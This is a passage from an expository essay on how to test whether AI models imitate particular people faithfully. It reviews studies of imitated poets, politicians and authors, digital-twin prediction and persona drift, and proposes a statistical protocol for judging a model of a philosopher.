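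Davis thinks the imitations were also poor likenesses. ChatGPT's Whitman poems were suitably expansive in mood and its Plath poems were suitably angry, but only its Shakespeare poems resembled the poet's style. All five Whitman imitations rhyme, although Whitman is famous for unrhymed verse. But one of the Chaucer "imitations" was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one of the Dickinson imitations began with a stanza that Dickinson wrote. Readers who said a human wrote those lines were right, but the study's scoring would have counted them as fooled.

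### Politicians who seemed less authentic than their imitations

The BBC's *Question Time* is a television debate in which politicians and other public figures answer questions from an audience. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) took 520 real answers by 112 speakers and had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate each speaker answering the same questions. The model received only the question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article. In June 2024, 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that any came from a machine.

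An earlier version, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), reports the differences as Cohen's d, and all of them favour the imitation.

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| One answer, the name and a short biography | 0.28 | – | – |
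| Both answers side by side and the name | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.84 |

The researchers calculated these values across answers, not across people, so they are closer to d_a than most effect sizes in psychology. An authenticity gap of 0.66 means a randomly chosen imitation would outscore a randomly chosen real answer about 68% of the time. The side-by-side figure divides by the spread of direct comparisons, so it has to be multiplied by √2, which gives 0.31. Averaging two people's ratings of each answer probably made all the gaps somewhat larger than they would be with one judge.

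Comparison thus roughly halved the imitation's lead in authenticity but did not reverse it. Seeing both answers might have made the imitation's oddities easier to notice. But the lead was also much smaller among participants who saw a single answer with a biography, so comparison isn't the only thing that can shrink it. Those participants did not also rate coherence and relevance, so they may have been less inclined to give a well-organised answer a high authenticity score.

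Authenticity ratings reflected more than coherence, though. The researchers also showed some real answers under the name and biography of another, randomly chosen speaker. Participants rated these 0.46 lower than the same answers under the right name, so they did consider who was supposed to be speaking. The mismatch was fairly easy to notice because the speakers ranged from ministers to business people and a sports personality. Using a party colleague's answer would have been a much harder test.

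Participants found the imitations more authentic than the speakers' real answers, but their authenticity ratings were a poor guide to whether an imitation expressed the speaker's views. They judged about half the imitations to differ in content from the real answer, and this judgment had almost no relation to how authentic they found the imitation. Herbold and colleagues then read 50 of the differing pairs closely and found that the imitation took a different position from the speaker's in 13. Because only about half of all pairs differed, this suggests a rate of about 13% across the whole set.

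In another 14 of the 50 pairs, the imitation answered the question and the real speaker did not. The opposite happened in only two. Answering the question raises a relevance score, but some politicians are known for avoiding questions, and an imitation of them that always answers directly misses that habit. The real speakers were also talking live, without time to prepare, so comparing their transcribed speech with composed text was bound to favour the model on coherence.

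Anyone who knew what to look for could have identified the imitations by their wording. The real speakers used phrases like "I think" far more often than the imitations did, whereas in the Dennett test "I think" was a sign that the model had written the answer. The imitations also repeated many more words from the question. In preliminary work, Herbold and colleagues used a program to sort real answers from imitated ones, and it was right 89% of the time, which is a d' of about 2.5 if it made both kinds of error equally often. The imitations would have failed a discrimination test with this program as the judge, even though the public rated them above the originals.

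### Fifty authors, two groups of readers and two questions

The verdict on the same texts can also depend on who judges them and what question the judges are asked. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) shows this with imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of these writers wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in the author's style, working from 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and an outline of the excerpt's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

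Readers compared a human's imitation of an author with an AI's imitation of the same author, without knowing which was which. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original excerpt and chose the imitation that better captured its style and voice. To judge quality, they saw only the two imitations and chose the better written one. The 28 writers were the trained readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates were the general readers.

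| Imitations and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: AI chosen | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, fidelity | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio of 8.16 means that trained readers chose the AI excerpt 2.86 times for each time they chose the human one, not about eight times. The ratio divides the odds that the AI excerpt won by the odds that the human one won. Since one wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, and the square root of 8.16 is 2.86. The AI therefore won 74% of the time, which matches the probability that Chakrabarty and colleagues publish. The percentages for prompted AI are new calculations by the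 same method.

With prompted AI, the verdict depended mostly on who was judging. Trained readers clearly thought the human imitations more faithful, while general readers were evenly split. General readers also hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.10, against 0.58 for trained readers), so the even split may not mean that they found the AI and human imitations equally faithful. Many may have seen no clear difference, or they may have looked for different things.

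After fine-tuning, it mattered more which question readers were asked. Trained readers chose the AI 74% of the time for fidelity but 58% for quality, which correspond to distances of 0.91 and 0.28. A developer who asked only "Which is better?" would have missed most of the effect of training on the author's books.

These results do not show that the fine-tuned AI could pass for the authors. Both excerpts in every pair were imitations, and the author's own text was shown as a reference, so nobody had to pick it out. Trained readers judged that the model came closer to Atwood than a talented student did, but both could have been far off. The student had read 20 samples for the task, whereas the model had trained on everything the author had published. Because the outline fixed the content, the fidelity question tested style and voice, not whether the model would have come up with the author's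 ideas.

Trained readers disliked the prompted excerpts partly because they sounded like AI. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts with high detector scores, a tendency that was far weaker among general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on trained readers, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. A cliché can reveal that a model wrote the text, but it is also bad writing and a departure from the author's style, so removing it can change the result of a discrimination test and the ratings for both quality and style.

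Not all of the trained readers stood by their choices after learning the source. In a related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers decided that the value of writing lay in process and intention instead when they learned that they had preferred AI writing.

Preferences in larger and more recent comparisons can be much weaker. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. With so many readers, that preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the distance is only about 0.14.

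### When a tell decides the result

Suppose nobody could distinguish a model's answers from Ruth's, except that 60% of the model's ended with "I hope this helps!". A friend who knew that Ruth never writes this would be right on those pairs and guess on the others, which gives 80% correct and a d' of 1.19. If the developer deleted the phrase, the friend would fall to 50% correct. A rating of the opinions in the answers would be the same before and after. In the Dennett test, "Dave" and "Jerry" could have helped judges in the same way without bearing on the philosophy.

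*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) suggests that readers rely on such cues with newer models too. Researchers had models revise people's posts, then asked readers whether AI had been involved. Readers' overall accuracy was near chance. How closely a revised post resembled its original made no difference to whether readers flagged it. But with every prompt, they flagged posts revised by Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than posts revised by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. Readers were apparently responding to each model's characteristic style.

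Telling a model not to sound like AI did not make readers flag its revisions less often. They flagged 44.6% of the posts revised with that instruction, compared with 38.7% of those revised with a simple request to refine the text.

The strength of a tell also depends on how well the judge knows AI writing, which has nothing to do with knowing the person. In a 2025 study listed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, a d' of only about 0.5. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that people who use language models for writing every day can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. If Ruth's friend started using a chatbot at work, he might become much better at spotting the model of her, although neither the model nor his knowledge of Ruth had changed. Software may find tells that no reader would.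 *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) points to statistical patterns in how predictable a text is as a more reliable sign than word choice.

A detail that gives the model away leaves a rubric rating unaffected only if the rater disregards it. For example, a friend who recognises the model by "I hope this helps!" may also score its opinions more harshly.

### What each combination of results can mean

Much of the apparent conflict between the methods comes from using the word "rating" for three different judgements. Quality is how good an answer is, whoever wrote it. Plausibility is whether this kind of person could have given it. Likeness is whether it matches how this particular person writes, thinks and reacts.

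The neighbour's suggestion to keep the footbridge open at weekends, with a steward at each end, would score well for quality. It might score reasonably well for plausibility among readers who know only that Ruth is a retired engineer with a newspaper column. It should score badly for likeness, because Ruth wants an inspection first. Aharoni and colleagues measured quality, as did both Ethicist studies. The authenticity ratings for *Question Time* and the ratings of what Dennett "might say" are closest to plausibility. The fidelity choices for the 50 authors measured likeness, but only of style.

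In the table below, "rated high" means rated at least as high as the person's own answers. "Not detected" means the judges were either guessing or mistook the imitation for the original.

| | Rated high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected** | It can mean a good likeness with a tell, or answers that judges like better than the person's own. It can't show that the model captures the person if the rating was for quality. | It can mean a poor imitation, or that judges recognised the machine and marked it down for that. An overall score can't show which, or whether the fault is in the manner or the views. |
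| **Not detected** | It can mean a good likeness, or judges who know too little about the person. It can't show that the opinions are the person's unless somebody has checked them. | It can mean that the rating covers something judges did not use when they guessed, such as facts or consistency. It can't show that the fault is too small to matter. |

The lower right cell may seem odd, but the self-contradictory chat about skipped classes in the study by Shi and colleagues probably belongs there.

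An imitation can also change cells when only the rating changes. People who did not suspect a machine rated the *Question Time* imitations high for authenticity. If they had known each speaker's record and scored the answers for agreement with it, the imitations that took the wrong position should have moved from the left column to the right.

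## How should a test for shallow imitation be built?

Suppose raters give a model of Ruth Ansell low marks for opinion, while her friends can't tell her real answers from the model's. The raters may have caught a shallow imitation, or they may be wrong about Ruth's opinions. These two results aren't enough to tell which. To find out whether one method catches shallow imitations better than the other, researchers need evidence of shallowness that comes from neither the raters nor the friends.

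A test can use deliberately shallow imitations, written in Ruth's voice but expressing an opinion she rejects. To test a finished model, researchers can instead check whether it predicts what Ruth says and does in response to questions the model has never seen.

### Predicting answers the model has not seen

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built models of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used opinion survey, and played games in which they divided real money with others. Two weeks later they answered everything again. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's latest version) what a person had told them, withheld the answers it had to predict, and asked it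 to respond as that person.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

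The best model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and people's consistency in their own answers. In the games, it did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The interviews helped the model predict what people thought about religion, family and politics, but not how they behaved when money was at stake. A model of Ruth might likewise predict her opinion of the council but not how much she would give to a fund for the footbridge.

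In a side experiment relevant to shallow imitation, the researchers replaced each interview with a list of bullet points, which kept the facts and removed the person's way of speaking. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so almost everything that helped the model predict a person's answers was in what the person said rather than how they said it.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Peng group that modelled influencers, are more sceptical in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They point out that the first version of Park and colleagues' work reported a "relative accuracy" of 85%, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. The newer result is 92% by that measure, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

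In their own 19 studies, they used GPT-4.1 to build "digital twins" of people who had answered more than 500 earlier questions. The twins and their human counterparts then answered new questions covering 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, only slightly above the 0.746 for a model given only the person's demographics and the 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

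The average correlation between twins and people was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for the demographic versions. So the detailed answers improved the correlation a little but barely improved accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while detailed twins answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but the detailed twins put the two people in the right order.

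It isn't clear why Park and colleagues had so much more success. They used a newer model, and they predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues mostly used unfamiliar tasks. The model alone may not explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without much improvement. For a test of shallow imitation, unfamiliar tasks are better, because a model can't answer them by repeating something close to what it has already read.

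Both teams also compared each model with a blank version that had no information about the person. The twins' answers were closer to the blank version's (an average gap of 0.175) than to the real person's (0.252). Park and colleagues' best models did better, agreeing with the person 73% of the time and with the blank version 64%. A developer can run this check on a single model. If a model of Ruth agrees with its blank version more than with Ruth, its answers mostly reflect the underlying model's defaults.

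These models chose from fixed answers, so none of them had to sound like anyone. A model is a shallow imitation if its prose matches the person's but its predictions are little better than the blank version's, so researchers have to measure both.

Predictions also have a weakness as evidence, because people change their minds. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a research proposal that reports no experiments, recommends comparing a model with the range of answers the person gives over time, never with a single answer. For example, a model of Dennett would not be a poor one just because it failed to predict his joke about building a robot by having a baby.

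### Who should judge, and what they should see

The judges need to know the person being imitated, say Ruth, because a stranger can't notice that an opinion isn't hers. But friends can also spot a machine by cues that have nothing to do with Ruth, so strangers should judge the same answers. If friends reach a d' of 1.2 and strangers reach 0.9, most of what the friends noticed was visible to anyone. If strangers score near zero instead, the friends' result is much better evidence that the model gets Ruth wrong.

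Researchers can also measure how well each judge knows Ruth by asking the judge to predict her answers to the new questions, which takes a few minutes. The predictions identify friends who know how she types but don't know her views. They also show how well a human who knows Ruth can predict her answers, which is a fairer standard for the model than perfect accuracy.

Brunet suggests giving judges separate instructions for each task, since "Is this a machine?" and "Is this a bad imitation of Ruth?" can lead them to look for different things. A judge who is asked only the first question has no reason to think about Ruth's opinions.

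The people who rate the model's answers should also rate Ruth's, blind and with the same rubric, so that the model is judged against her scores rather than the maximum score. A human impersonator, like the friends in the Personal Imitation Game, provides another reference point. If friends acting as judges pick Ruth over the model 70% of the time, the model is more convincing than her sister if they pick Ruth over the sister 95% of the time, but less convincing if they do so only 60% of the time.

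### Removing tells and changing one thing at a time

The simplest way to keep length and formatting from giving the model away is to have Ruth, the model and the impersonator all write 60 to 80 words in plain text. Nobody then has to cut the model's answers short, as the Dennett team did. The same rule should remove stock phrases such as "I hope this helps!" from every answer, including Ruth's.

Human judges can't certify that no tells remain, because software may still find some. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested a program that compares only writing style. Given 500 words by a person and two possible continuations, one by the same person and one by GPT-4o, the program picked the human one 82% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o as a judge. With podcast transcripts, the program was right every time and GPT-4o only 33% of the time. Perhaps the transcripts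 had formatting habits that the program matched and that GPT-4o took for signs of a machine. Running such a program on the final answers shows how much stylistic evidence is left, though some of it may be real differences in manner that the test is supposed to include.

Near misses allow a cleaner test because the researchers decide what is wrong with each answer. One near miss keeps Ruth's style but changes her opinion, and another keeps her opinion but changes the style. These are harder than the cases Li and colleagues used for PRISM, which differed by a whole personality trait. If a rubric works, the answer with the wrong opinion should lose marks only for opinion, and the answer with the wrong style should lose marks only for wording. If an answer loses marks for both, the judges are scoring their general impression of it instead of rating opinion and wording separately.

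Somebody has to check that the near misses kept Ruth's style. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, describe measures of style that don't need a judge. They counted features such as hedges, questions and filler words in conversations by eight simulated customers, and compared short sequences of letters in each customer's messages. Their AUC is the chance that two conversations by the same customer are more alike than two by different customers. For Ruth, an AUC near 0.5 would mean that her answers resemble the near misses as much as they resemble each other. Konnelly and colleagues warn that text can match a specified style and still sound unnatural, so a human reader should check the near misses too.

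Another option is to forbid judges to use style. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, tried this with language models that imitated each other. In their Generalized Turing Test, a judge talks to a partner that is either a copy of the judge or a different model imitating it, with equal probability. They define the judge's distinguishing advantage as:

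advantage = proportion correct − 1/2

An imitator passes if the judge's advantage is no greater than a small threshold chosen beforehand. A judge who is reliably wrong has a negative advantage, so the imitator also passes in that case. Brunet instead uses |2 × proportion correct − 1|, which treats a judge who is right 20% of the time as just as discriminating as one who is right 80% of the time. Brunet's measure is better for testing a model of a person.

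In some trials, the researchers told the judge to ignore tone, formatting and claims about identity and to ask at least one substantive question, for example about mathematics or planning. In others, they also told it to ask the hardest questions whose answers it could check. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

| Model imitating Claude | Caught with no restriction | Caught without style cues | Caught without style cues, using hard questions |
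|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Claude recognised its own copies at least 97% of the time in every condition. For Gemini, its advantage fell from 0.26 to 0.02 without style cues and recovered to 0.10 with hard questions. In standard units (d'), it fell from about 1.9 to 0.5, then rose to 1.3. These figures are rough because most come from 25 conversations of each kind.

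As far as these questions could show, Gemini's imitation differed from Claude mainly in style. Ministral is a much smaller model, and Claude could still catch it even when Claude had to ignore style. A shallow imitation of Ruth should also be detectable without style, because its fault lies in what it says. If friends can no longer pick out a model of her once they have to ignore style, they were probably relying on its manner. The instruction to ignore style changed what the judges asked, but it can't guarantee that they disregarded every stylistic cue in the replies. The substantive questions also tested ability, whereas questions for Ruth would have to test her views.

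### Follow-up questions, long conversations and pressure

A single answer gives a model few chances to go wrong. In a small experiment, Mitropolsky and colleagues limited the number of questions a judge could ask. Claude detected Gemini 40% of the time with one question and 90% of the time with three or more. Ministral, a weak judge, did not improve with extra questions. Follow-ups help judges who know what to ask, so Ruth's friends should write the follow-up questions. "Why?" is a good first one, because a shallow imitation may reach her conclusion about the footbridge by luck but is less likely to also give her reason.

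Models can also lose a character gradually. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 exchanges. The researchers cut each conversation at several points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut. As the conversations grew longer, the models' style, consistency and knowledge of the character all got worse. Their personality test scores moved away from the character's and towards the same model's scores when it had no character to play. The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may stay in character for longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier evidence of significant drift within eight exchanges.

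The same technique works for a real person. Researchers can ask a model of Ruth about the council at the start of a conversation and again after 50 exchanges about train times. They don't need Ruth for this, because they already have her answers. But Brunet knows of no study in which judges talked to a model of someone for weeks or months to see when they noticed.

Pressure tests try to make the model drop its character immediately. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to take on invented personas, such as a sarcastic assistant and a remorseful one. They then told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, and had a program guess the persona from the reply. Personas that came only from a prompt often collapsed into the ordinary helpful assistant, while trained ones held up better. In another test, an untrained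 model gave the first answer in its usual voice, and the trained model had to respond to "Tell me more". The program scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect, at recognising the persona in Llama's reply after the full training method, and 0.79 after only the first stage.

This kind of test mostly measures manner. A model could stay gruff under pressure and still abandon Ruth's opinion, so a test for shallow imitation should put pressure on the opinion itself. The test should include bad reasons for changing that opinion, such as "everyone in town disagrees with you", and good ones, such as a new inspection report that finds the bridge sound. Ruth would ignore the first and accept the second. A model that gives in to both is too agreeable, and one that resists both exaggerates her stubbornness. The only way to be sure how Ruth would react is to put the same challenges to her.

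### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose friends can really pick Ruth's answer 65% of the time in a two-way test, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. For a true accuracy of p, the number of independent trials they need is about:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

With p = 0.65, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.40 = 1.38. Dividing by 0.15 and squaring gives 85 trials. This is slightly too low because scores come in whole numbers. With 85 trials, 52 correct just misses significance, so the friends need 53, and their chance of success is only about 74%. With 90 trials they need 55, and the chance rises to 81%.

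Showing that friends can't tell the difference takes far more. No finite number of trials can prove that accuracy is exactly 50%, so researchers choose a margin, such as five points either way. They then have to rule out both an accuracy of 55% or more and an accuracy of 45% or less. In practice, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between 45% and 55%. If true accuracy is exactly 50%, an 80% chance of success requires:

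n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

| Aim | d' at that accuracy | Independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 65% from 50% | 0.54 | 85 |
| Tell 60% from 50% | 0.36 | 194 |
| Tell 55% from 50% | 0.18 | 783 |
| Show accuracy is within 10 points of 50% | – | 215 |
| Show accuracy is within 5 points of 50% | – | 860 |

With 860 trials, the observed score has to fall between about 47.8% and 52.2% to show that the true accuracy is within the margin. If the true accuracy is 52%, well inside the margin, this will happen only about 55% of the time.

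When judges don't score significantly above chance, the test may be too small. Wellyanto and colleagues ran 20 trials comparing the author with his model. With that many trials, friends whose true accuracy is 65% will fail to score significantly above chance about three times in four.

An average can hide a pattern even when the sample is large. If half of Ruth's friends are right 70% of the time and the other half 30%, the average is 50%, even though all of them perceive a difference. The Dennett experts' score on the robot question also hid a pattern. Researchers therefore need to check the spread across judges and across questions, as well as the average. A model that lacks Ruth's views can also pass if no question touches on them, however many people take the test.

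Judgements by the same friend, or about the same question, are also not independent. When every judge makes the same number of judgements, and every question receives the same number, the effective sample is roughly:

effective n = n / [1 + (a − 1)r + (b − 1)s]

Here a is the number of judgements per judge, b is the number per question, r is the correlation between judgements by the same judge, and s is the correlation between judgements of the same question. Ten friends who each judge 20 questions make 200 judgements. If both correlations are 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 0.95 + 0.45 = 2.4, so the 200 judgements count as only about 83 independent ones.

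### A protocol for a philosopher

In a hypothetical example, Olsen, a philosopher who has published for 30 years, agrees to take part in the test. A developer has built a model of her and freezes it before the test begins, so that nothing she writes afterwards can influence it.

First, Olsen answers 200 new multiple-choice questions about cases she has never discussed in print. They cover her verdicts, her reasons and how she would respond to objections. She answers them again two weeks later. The model answers the same questions, as does a blank version that is told only her field and school of thought.

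Suppose Olsen repeats 84% of her answers, the blank version matches 55% of them and the model matches 61%. The model has covered 6 of the 29 points between the blank version and Olsen, or about 21%. If the model alone was right on 36 questions and the blank version alone on 24, this lead isn't statistically significant and could be luck. The researchers call a model shallow if it covers less than half the distance and its prose resembles Olsen's by the stylistic measures. Half is an arbitrary boundary, but they set it in advance so that nobody can move it later.

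Olsen then writes answers of 60 to 80 words to 40 open questions. The researchers collect four other answers to each.

| Answer | How they get it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | The model's first attempt that fits the length | The imitation under test |
| Student's answer | A former student imitates Olsen | Human baseline |
| Her style, another view | Another philosopher supplies an argument Olsen rejects, and a skilled editor puts it in her style | A shallow imitation by design |
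| Her view, another style | The editor restates her argument in textbook prose | Checks that wording and opinion get separate scores |

Olsen reads the last two kinds and replaces any that she thinks misdescribe her view. Her judgment is the outside evidence that the shallow imitations are shallow.

The judges are 32 experts on Olsen's work. The researchers pair up the experts and randomly assign one in each pair to choose between answers and the other to rate them. The chooser sees two answers to each of 40 questions, Olsen's and one of the others, with ten questions for each kind of comparison and the order of the answers varied. The rater sees the same 80 answers one at a time, with the two answers to each question a week apart. The rater scores each answer from 0 to 100 for wording, opinion and reasoning, and the finer scale reduces ties. No expert does both tasks, so raters can't repeat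 an earlier choice. Another 32 people who know Olsen only from a one-page profile follow the same procedure.

For ten of the questions, an outside critic writes one good and one bad objection to Olsen's position. Olsen and the model each reply to both, and the experts judge the replies in the same two formats. The researchers also ask the model the 200 multiple-choice questions again after 50 exchanges about unrelated tasks and compare its score with the original 61%.

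They write down the analysis before anyone judges an answer:

1. The main comparison uses only the shallow imitations. It sets the share of pairs in which choosers picked Olsen against the share in which raters gave her the higher opinion score, with ties counted as half. A second analysis uses the average of all three scores, since many developers would report only that.

2. Each format yields 160 judgements of these pairs, ten per expert and four per question. With correlations of 0.05, they are worth 160 / 1.6 = 100 independent ones. That is enough to detect a difference between 60% and 80%, which needs about 82 in each format, but not one between 65% and 80%, which needs about 138.

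3. Ten pairs per expert are too few to calculate a separate d' for each. The researchers instead fit one statistical model per format that allows for differences between experts and between questions, and convert the results to d'.

4. Strangers should score near 50% on the shallow imitations, because the profile doesn't include Olsen's views on these cases. If they score much higher, a tell has survived, and the experts' results on those pairs can't count as evidence that they noticed the opinions.

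5. The researchers report the developer's model beside the student, with an interval for the difference in d'. They interpret low opinion scores as correct detection only if the multiple-choice questions also showed that the model was shallow.

6. Nobody claims that the model is indistinguishable from Olsen. If judgements about the same question have a correlation of 0.05, then 40 questions are worth at most 40 / 0.05 = 800 independent trials, however many experts take part. Showing that accuracy is within five points of chance would require more questions as well as more experts.

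If the raters do better in the main comparison, it may be because their rubric included an instruction to look at opinions. To find out, the researchers could recruit 16 more experts, show them the same pairs and ask which answer expresses an opinion closer to Olsen's.
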